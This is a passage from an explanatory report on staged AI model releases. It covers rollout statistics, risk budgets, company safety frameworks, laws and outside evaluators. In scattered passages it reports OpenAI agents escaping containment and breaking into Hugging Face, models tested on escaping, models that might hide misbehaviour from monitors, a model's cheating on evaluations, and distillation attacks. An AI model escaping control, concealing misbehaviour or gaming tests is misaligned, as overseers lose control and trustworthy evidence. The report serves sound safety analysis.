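The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a launch at a leading company, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the right limit. The published details come mostly from Jain's statements and one *Wall Street Journal* report, and they don't include the limit the model failed to meet. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

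### The arguments for and against slowing down

Baronchelli compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wants developers to slow deployment while risks remain unaddressed, and to continue the research needed to understand them. Amodei is also convinced that companies developing powerful AI must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". But he rejects stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and protect their models.

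On this view, the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. Business Today reports that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company was clearly using the time, but the number of issues fixed doesn't measure how much safer its models became. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cases where time also lets people reduce the danger, and find that an adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee.

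Opponents of slowing think its supporters exaggerate the danger. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", CBS News reports. The investor David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that some caution was warranted but that the warnings were "becoming a panic", and that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Trump called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and pointed to the economic benefits of the AI boom. Others fear that restrictions on research would let China overtake the United States.

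Part of this dispute is about the probability and size of a disaster, and the break-even formula shows why it is hard to settle. With a loss of 1,000 units, even a 1% chance of a flaw justifies the four-week stage. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% would reject the stage, and a few years without a disaster would not prove either estimate wrong.

Sacks's proposal raises the separate question of whether companies would bear enough of the harm to make good decisions. In the earlier example, a company that paid a fifth of the damage and received half the benefit would skip a worthwhile stage whenever the chance of a flaw was between 4.5% and 11.25%. Liability or insurance could narrow that range, but a company cannot pay for a loss larger than everything it owns.

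The argument about China is stronger against slowing research than against holding a finished model. OpenAI could keep working on its next model while it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although a long hold would deprive a developer of revenue and experience with users. Anthropic's postponed training run is closer to what the critics fear. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude for longer, roughly six months, because it was unsure of the model's safety properties.

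WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the latest delay. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because it reflects one day's trading less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public, and the essay announcing the delay also covered much else.

Some experts would rather change who makes release decisions than how quickly companies release. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that "slowing down AI development isn't the point" and called for clear regulation led by governments. Rules that bind every developer would weaken the excuse that a rival will release anyway, at least for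 rivals under the regulator's jurisdiction.

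## Choosing the stages: size, length, order of access and gates

A company that releases a system in stages has to decide how many people to admit at each stage, who they will be, how long to wait and what result would justify moving to the next one. It can work out most of this by identifying the assumption each stage is meant to test. The invented company plans to go from 1,000 weekly users to 100,000 and then to 100 million, but it picked these round numbers before asking what it wanted to learn from each stage.

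### How many conversations a stage needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant has a serious failure that occurs once in a million conversations. At general availability, that would mean 1,000 failures a week. The rule of three gives the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one:

*conversations needed = 3 ÷ (failure rate × share of failures noticed)*

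If monitoring catches every failure, the company needs 3 million conversations. If it catches half, the company needs 6 million. At ten conversations per user per week, that takes:

| Weekly users | If monitoring catches every failure | If monitoring catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 weeks | 600 weeks |
| 100,000 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 5 million | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 100 million | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

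The first stage is far too small to test for this failure. Its 1,000 users will hold 40,000 conversations in the planned four weeks, enough to find a failure that occurs about once in 13,000 conversations. But the stage is large enough to test the register's entry on sensitive requests, which requires only a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the first week.

The formula counts conversations, but some failures depend on who the user is. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice only to people who take a particular combination of medicines, and one user in 50,000 does. A stage with 1,000 users has a 2% chance of including such a person, however long it lasts, while a stage with 100,000 users has an 86% chance. Running a small stage for longer is therefore a poor substitute for admitting more people.

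A stage can reveal a failure only if the failure happens to somebody. If the true rate is one in a million and monitoring catches half, 6 million conversations will contain about six failures. A stage with the same chance of detecting a one-in-a-billion failure would also contain about six, because it would need a thousand times as many conversations. A company that stops at the first failure it notices will have caused about two on average, plus any that occur while its staff respond. That may be acceptable if each failure costs somebody $500. If a single failure could kill many people, even the smallest stage is too risky, and the company has to rule the failure out before it gives anyone access.

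One failure is also poor evidence of how common the problem is. If the company monitors 3 million conversations perfectly and finds one case, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 120 million to one in 540,000. At general availability, there could be between eight and 1,900 failures a week.

### Expanding under a risk budget

Software companies have long released updates to a growing share of their users. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a fixed schedule that spreads an update over seven days. A fixed schedule is simple, but it takes no account of what happens to the first users. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage from the results so far. The company starts by setting a budget, meaning the total net harm it will accept during the rollout, and the highest chance it will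 accept of exceeding that budget. At each stage it then does the following:

1. Give the new version to a random group of users and leave the others with the old one.
2. Compare the two groups to estimate how much harm the new version has caused, and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. Work out how much of the budget remains.
4. Admit as many users to the next stage as possible while keeping the chance of overspending within that stage's limit.

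The rollout grows until half the users have the new version, which gives the most precise comparison. If the limits for the stages are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the overall risk satisfies:

*chance of exceeding the budget ≤ 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δₜ)*

Three stages with a limit of 1% each therefore carry a total risk of at most about 3%.

In a simplified example, the invented company sets a harm budget of $100,000 and limits the chance of exceeding it to 1% per stage. Before the first stage, it thinks there is a 1% chance that the net harm exceeds $20 per user, so it can admit 5,000 people. If the harm turns out to be $2 per user, or $10,000 in total, $90,000 of the budget remains. If the company now sees only a 1% chance of more than $4 per user, it can admit 22,500 users in the next stage. If the harm had instead been $15 per user, only $25,000 would remain. With a new upper estimate of $18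 per user, the company could admit fewer than 1,400 people, so the next stage would automatically be smaller than the first.

Li, Mao and Bojinov tested the algorithm on simulated rollouts with ten stages of 500 users each, and allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. The rollouts exceeded it about 1.2% of the time for four kinds of data, including some that did not follow the bell curve the method assumes. They also compared the algorithm's schedules with a real six-stage rollout at LinkedIn, using simulated users because the individual records were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without a budget, but it roughly matched what the algorithm would recommend if the company saved part of a budget for the later stages. This suggests the algorithm gives sensible schedules for ordinary software updates.

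Because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones, it failed when the new version became steadily more harmful with each stage. Harm that takes time to appear causes a similar problem. Suppose the assistant does $10 of damage to every user, but only after eight weeks, and each stage lasts four weeks. The first stage, with 5,000 users, seems harmless, so the company lowers its upper estimate to $2 per user and admits another 50,000. By the time the first damage appears, the company is already committed to $550,000 of harm, more than five times its budget.

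The algorithm also assumes that what happens to one user does not affect the others. That is reasonable for a new button in an app, but not for a method of evading filters, which one person can discover and thousands can copy. Rare disasters are also a problem because an early stage may be too small to reveal them. A fault that affects one user in a million and costs $10 million averages $10 per user, but a stage with 5,000 users has a 99.5% chance of ending without a case. The company would take the absence of cases as good news and expand. A risk budget therefore suits common, quickly visible harms, such as wrong answers that users report within days. For other harms, the company needs separate limits that stay in place even if the early stages go well.

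### Who should have access first

Li and colleagues choose users at random, but AI developers usually start with people they know. Each possible first group can test some assumptions and not others:

| First users | What they can test well | Why their results may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Long, realistic tasks under close supervision | They know the system and seldom want to abuse it |
| Vetted experts | Severe weaknesses in their own fields | A few people cover few subjects, and they search for faults on purpose |
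| Defenders, such as security teams | Whether the system helps repair flaws before attackers can use it | Trusted people show little about abuse |
| Paying customers | Reliability in regular work | Free users may ask for different things |
| Random users | How often failures occur in ordinary use | They include few skilled attackers |

A first stage limited to staff keeps outsiders from using the agent, but an agent with an internet connection can still harm them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers. Staff may also use versions without the public product's guardrails, so a malicious employee could do more damage than a customer.

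The best order of access depends on the harm. If a model is good at finding security flaws, giving it to defenders first lets them repair software before criminals have the same help. The invented assistant's main danger is bad medical advice, so pharmacists would be more useful as first users because they can recognise a wrong dose that an ordinary user would accept. Randomly chosen users should come next, because the pharmacists' results will not show how often ordinary people receive bad advice.

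A company can also restrict functions instead of users. It might give everyone in the preview a version that only answers questions, and add the ability to order medicines later. This reduces the possible damage, but good results from answering questions are weak evidence about ordering medicines, so the new function needs its own stage.

### What early users cannot show

Preview users are often more experienced and more interested in the technology than the public. Suppose that 80% of the invented company's preview users are professionals, who raise sensitive subjects in 2% of their conversations, while other users do so in 10%. The preview average is then 3.6%, below the 5% in the register. If professionals make up only 10% of the public, the average after general release will be 9.2%.

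The company can correct for this by weighting each group according to its share of the public, but only for groups it knows about and has included. If no teenagers took part in the preview, weighting can't show how the assistant treats them. Filling some of the places by lottery is a better remedy, but a lottery among people on a waiting list represents only those who chose to join it.

Few companies can hold back a product for a year to check for slow harms, such as a decline in students' writing skills. A shorter stage can still give advance warning if the harm depends on how long someone has used the system. Suppose a harm appears after 26 weeks of use, and general release comes eight weeks after the preview begins. The preview users will reach 26 weeks when the first public users have reached only 18, which gives the company eight weeks to act before the harm reaches the public. To use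 this head start, the company has to keep following the preview group after the preview ends and compare it with similar people who do not use the assistant.

Longer observation helps less against people who hide what they are doing. Someone who finds a way around the filters during a preview has a reason to keep quiet until general release, when the method would be worth much more. Using it earlier would reveal it to the company while there are few people to exploit. A reward for reporting weaknesses gives such people a reason to come forward. A model that conceals its misbehaviour from monitors could also do so throughout a preview of any length.

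OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that learning about misuse can take years. The company released the model through an API in 2020, partly to earn money and partly because it could restrict access if people misused it. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that the release had taught it about safety and misuse "over several years". It also described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing a later model. A preview of a few weeks would probably have ended before anyone discovered these hackers.

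### Writing the gates

A gate should specify the result that opens the next stage, the result that holds the system where it is, and who decides. The number of failures it allows also matters, because a gate that allows none can hold back a system that is much better than required. Suppose the limit is one failure in a million conversations, monitoring is perfect, and the gate requires 3 million conversations without a failure. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but a system ten times better, with one failure in 10 million, still has a 26% chance of being held back.

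A gate that allows up to two failures in 6.3 million conversations gives the bad system the same 5% chance of passing, but holds back the good one less than 3% of the time. The stage takes about twice as long. The company must choose between these gates in advance, because if it starts with the strict one and switches after seeing one or two failures, the bad system's chance of passing rises to about 8%.

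Changes during a stage cause a similar problem. If the company updates the model after two clean weeks, those weeks are no longer direct evidence about the version it wants to release, so the count should start again for any failure the update could affect. Weeks when the monitoring did not work should not count either. If a company expects to change the product, Li, Mao and Bojinov recommend reserving part of the risk budget for later stages. In one of their simulations, where a product began as harmful and became beneficial, keeping a reserve made the rollout faster overall.

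With these rules, the invented company could replace its original plan with this one:

| Stage | Assumption it tests | Size and length | Result that opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | Pharmacists cannot easily obtain dangerous advice | 50 people, two weeks | The company has fixed and retested every serious fault |
| First public stage | At most 5% of conversations are sensitive | 1,000 weekly users chosen by lottery, four weeks | At most 70 sensitive conversations in a random 1,000 from the first week |
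| Limited preview | Serious failures occur less than once in a million conversations | 100,000 weekly users, eight weeks | No serious failure noticed |
| Wide preview | Serious failures occur less than once in 10 million conversations | 5 million weekly users, four weeks | No serious failure noticed |

The limited preview lasts eight weeks. The company needs six weeks of conversations because it expects to notice only half of the failures, and users may take two more weeks to report harm. The new wide preview avoids a jump from 100,000 users to 100 million. It needs only 60 million conversations, which 5 million people hold in a little over a week, and the rest of the time is for late reports and repairs. The whole plan takes 18 weeks, and the company would have to use the break-even calculation to check whether each stage is worth its delay.

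### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it moves its own models from training to release. It divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. The protections it relies on change along the way, as summarised by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

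| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for everyday work, outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it more widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

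OpenAI does not yet trust its frontier models' *alignment* (whether the models themselves behave as their developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it trains them on a cluster of machines cut off from the internet. It also restricts what each model can do and separates the work from the underlying computer. It tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. The tests are more demanding than a replay of the July incident, but they may still miss an escape route that a later model would find.

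OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this shortens only the part of the response that follows the instruction. When a model in training reached the internet in September, a person was soon checking the alert, but staff did not stop the work until two and a half hours later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had announced in August that its teams should pause activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered the September alert, staff took much longer than it allowed.

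Moving a model to internal deployment greatly increases risk because staff can give it access to the internet, Slack, and OpenAI's source code and internal systems. OpenAI can then no longer rely mainly on containment. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. It also replays past coding tasks and installs the same misuse classifiers that it uses for public deployment.

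Before external deployment, OpenAI adds tests, including automated attacks on the safeguards and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. It also reviews the alerts that its monitors raised during internal use, so the internal stage supplies evidence for the next gate. But alerts from employees' work are weak evidence about customers who deliberately misuse the model.

After release, investigators look for misuse across several accounts, which a filter that checks single conversations would miss, but by then the users they are looking for already have access. The safety reviews are also largely internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. To judge whether the gates are strict, an outsider would need to know what results each gate requires, as well as what kinds of test it uses.

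OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a similar gate in training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and scoring. The paper treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, since each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody has yet had to address in a safety argument.

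### Mythos, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Developers released several powerful models in steps in 2026, more to limit access than to measure failure rates. Anthropic used a phased rollout for Claude Mythos, and IBM describes OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June as an echo of it. OpenAI's similar approach shows that the practice was spreading, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had learned anything from its first users.

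The GPT-5.6 preview began with a request from the US government. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, and the stated concern was misuse of the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

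About 20 organisations reportedly had early access. Keeping the group that small can limit misuse, but it provides only a weak test of how the model behaves outside the group. If one organisation in 50 uses a set-up that would reveal a particular flaw, a group of 20 has only a 33% chance of including one. Approving each customer checks whether that customer is trustworthy but doesn't show whether the model is safe with unapproved customers. Lauren McHugh Olende of IBM criticised the group as small and largely undisclosed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the preview could have revealed.

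Stan and IBM both wrote around the start of the preview, so they could describe its purpose but not its results. The restriction had a clear and possibly good reason, but a preview counts as evidence for a wider release only if someone can point to what it found, or to a serious flaw that it was large enough to detect but didn't find.

GPT-6 Astra had a more detailed justification. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

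Two days later, OpenAI opened Astra to some customers of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity defenders. Other paying customers were to follow, but not people on the free or cheapest plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The strongest cyber functions remained limited to a small group of trusted defenders. That restriction probably improved security more than giving defenders access a few days early, since they can repair little software in that time.

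At launch, OpenAI said its other paying customers would get access "over the coming days", as quoted in Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. It set the timetable before the first customers had produced any results, so the expansion looks more like a schedule than a gate, although OpenAI could presumably have stopped it after a serious problem. The wait annoyed subscribers. Altman apologised for the "messy rollout", and OpenAI offered them compensation for each day without access. Daily compensation makes a limited stage more expensive to extend, just when the company may need more time. A stage of a few days can reveal overloaded servers and obvious faults, but not the slow or hidden harms discussed above.

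OpenAI made documented improvements while it delayed training before Astra's launch, but they came from an accident and internal tests, not from the limited release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of this work to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's abilities. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and expanded its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer so that smaller runs could provide evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Help Net Security reports that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

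OpenAI made another improvement after Astra was public. Attackers can try to extract a model's hidden reasoning and use it to train a copy without the same safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it had at release, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test used automated attackers, which OpenAI could have run before launch, so it doesn't show that a staged release was needed to find the weakness.

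Outsiders could judge these rollouts more easily if developers recorded what they learned at each stage. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, recommends in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) that developers try frontier models in limited settings before full deployment and document the lessons and changes from each round. The group calls this practice "emerging and less-explored", and expects disclosure to change as people learn how well it works. For Astra, a useful record would include a fault that the Daybreak customers found in the first days, the date OpenAI fixed it, and whether the fix delayed access for anyone else.

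## How company frameworks and laws state the assumptions

An outsider can judge a release gate only if the developer has published it. The first place to look for one is a *frontier safety framework*, a policy explaining how a developer identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Rules in California and the European Union now refer to these frameworks, so their wording can have legal consequences.

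### What four developers have written

OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and Meta an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Under each, the developer describes the dangers it is worried about, tests new models for them and commits to some form of protection. The frameworks date from different times, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026.

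| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Meta (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting of use | High-risk models need safeguards before release; the most dangerous need them during development too | Outside releases and some large internal ones | Models in public and internal use | Five kinds of deployment, from internal use to open release |
| Severity | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Harm at "severe scale" | Catastrophic harm | Named catastrophic outcomes in three fields |
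| Safeguards | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A safety case must show that the risk is manageable | A regular risk report explains how they match the threats | Must be "defined, implemented, and validated" |
| Marginal risk | For biology, compares a model with the tools available in 2021 | Counts "additional" expected harm | A pause depends on having a clear lead over competitors | Asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat |
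| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | A Google governance body | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Review | Rewrite under way | At least yearly | Risk reports every three to six months | At least yearly |

An outsider could apply OpenAI's figures for severe harm more easily than any other entry. Words such as "sufficiently" and "substantially" require judgement. At Meta, staff usually make that judgement in a threat-modelling exercise, where they work out how much the model, with its safeguards on, would help someone carry out a particular attack.

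Exposure has no row in the table because the thresholds describe what a model can do or how much it would help an attacker. A system with 1,000 users and one with 100 million can therefore fall into the same category. The number of users matters more in Meta's definition of a "controlled deployment", a trial with a limited percentage of a product's users. If a model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before such a trial. On a service with a billion users, a 1% trial would still reach ten million people, 100 times as many as the invented company's limited preview.

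These texts would give the invented company little help with its main danger, wrong medical advice. Meta limits its framework to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and handles other risks through separate procedures. This division is reasonable, but it means a model can stay below every threshold in a framework and still cause thousands of ordinary injuries.

The companies differ most on marginal risk. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline, so small increases in risk from successive releases still count. But it allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's current policy no longer promises a pause when the company lacks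 both adequate safeguards and a significant lead over a competitor. Both exceptions assume that a company can tell what its rivals' models can do and how well the rivals protect them.

Meta starts by choosing a "reference class" of comparable models, including those from other developers, and uses it to anticipate risks and decide what to test. This is useful if the new model is similar to them. If it has an ability that none of the others had, the comparison may lead Meta to choose the wrong tests. Meta therefore also holds workshops with experts to look for new kinds of threat.

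The framework is less clear about who makes the final decision. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and oversees all testing and mitigation. Employees may report violations anonymously, but the reports go to both executives as well as an internal governance team, so a report that one of them wrongly approved a model would also reach that person.

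The same document has unusually definite rules on when an assessment goes out of date. Meta promises to update its published report after a major incident, or when it gives a model more freedom, for example by moving from a closed deployment to an open release. Events like these belong in the last line of a register entry.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) assesses the commitments of all twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. Each of the 780 judgements, one per criterion for each company, includes a score, the passages that support it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

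Under this scheme, a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. The invented company could write, for example, that if more than 70 of 1,000 conversations are sensitive, its filters must stop 95% of harmful outputs instead of 80%, and that it will admit no more users until they do. It would also need a calculation showing that these measures keep the remaining harm below its limit.

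Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion:

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 54% |
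| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore score three times the median by adopting commitments that at least one competitor had made. The remaining 46 points are for practices that no company had fully committed to. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the categories they already knew. For measures against loss of control, companies often described research they hoped to do.

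The most important finding for predicting releases is that most companies left themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development. They used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final say or could veto a decision. A company that promises to consider a pause can consider one, decide against it, and still keep its promise. Outsiders therefore cannot predict what the company will do, and would struggle to prove afterwards that it had broken its word.

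Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken together. Some revisions to company frameworks had made commitments weaker or less specific. Without a published list of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had learned something or given in to commercial pressure.

The percentages deserve some caution because SaferAI's researchers helped to write the proposal behind the criteria, and different weights would produce different totals. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present in the published text, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so careful procedures that a developer never published would not count. Anthropic and Meta have also replaced the versions that the study covered. The passages about discretion are stronger evidence than the totals,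 since anyone can check whether a company wrote "may". In its newer version, Meta still promises only to give authorities a summary of risks from internal use "as appropriate".

### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons to avoid rigid promises. Meta says it has no fixed set of tests because the science is young and new abilities require new tests. For example, once a model can write code to a certain standard, Meta will usually test whether it could help with cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical given this uncertainty, and that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience managing risk.

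A precise rule can also fail in ways its writers did not expect. Suppose a company had promised in 2025 to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The company could have released the model under the first estimate but would have had to hold it back under the other two, and nobody had thought to specify how cheating should be scored.

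These arguments are better reasons for letting companies choose their tests than for leaving unclear who decides and what happens after a bad result. A company doesn't need new science to name the person who can stop a launch. Yet the gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. The median score for a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A developer could stay free to change its tests and still commit to publishing each change, with reasons, before it sees the new model's results.

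Others object to leaving the decision with developers at all, however well they explain it. Hashim, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, wrote that the public was relying on a private company "grading its own homework". He objected that OpenAI, which would profit from the release, also decided whether it was safe, but he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

### What the law requires

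The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. Developers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta declined, so it had to show compliance by other means.

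Signatories to the code must say in advance what level of risk they would accept and justify that level. They define measurable tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, they must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

The code also requires a safety margin, which has to allow for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards and for changes in the risk. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks. If better tools could raise a test score by half, the developer should act when a model reaches about 27%. The margin depends heavily on the guess about how much tools could raise the score. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by a factor of about 14. To allow for an improvement that large, the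 developer would have to act at less than 3%.

US states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that includes how they manage risks from internal use. They must review it at least once a year and explain any important change. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

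This arrangement gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since a promise to pause at a stated test score is much easier to break than a promise to act appropriately. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for themselves. A kinder reading is that a second document lets a company set more ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short. In either case, the $1 million fine is small, since a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every 18 hours.

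California also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk could therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but fall below a developer's own definition of severe harm.

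New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes California's SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills, all of which Anthropic backed. The bills make it easier to see how developers make release decisions, but SB 53 does not require outside approval for a release.

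As Lawfare explains, the California and New York laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, although some startups dispute that this spares them the cost of compliance. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of how many people a system could affect. If the invented company gave its assistant away to 100 million people and earned $50 million from advertising, it would fall far below the threshold.

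The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as one reason for inviting outside evaluators, but nobody could use it to compel a signatory to keep inviting them.

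Companies can also face lawsuits under laws that don't mention release gates. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

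### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators in the same week as that lawsuit. Each has a different task, so each can test different assumptions:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Assumption it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitors would catch a model that hides its behaviour |
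| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can keep watch over its most powerful training |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Those tests measure what OpenAI needs to know |
| Goodfire | Analyse models while they are being trained | Staff can find and correct faults before training ends |

According to ITPro, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and may talk to the engineers responsible. This access would give them much better evidence than they could get from a finished product. It could show, for example, whether a model learned during training to hide misbehaviour or whether staff ignored a monitor's alerts.

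OpenAI grants access according to what it thinks each evaluation needs, which makes it harder for evaluators to find problems in areas OpenAI did not think were relevant. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings. None of the four tasks covers how many people will use a model or how badly it could hurt them, so the assumptions about exposure and severity would still rest on the developer's estimates.

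Anthropic committed in September to "embedded" evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Amodei writes that this work has begun. METR could review the company's internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Outsiders could hardly have learned this by testing a released model. The estimate matters for release decisions because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to prepare safeguards for the next level of ability.

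thezvi welcomes the evaluators but argues that companies have not delivered the full access they promised, since they also want to protect trade secrets. Whoever reads an evaluator's report should therefore look for what the evaluator asked to see and did not get. A report that finds no problems is much weaker evidence if the company refused several requests.

### Amodei's proposals for mandatory tests and a waiting period

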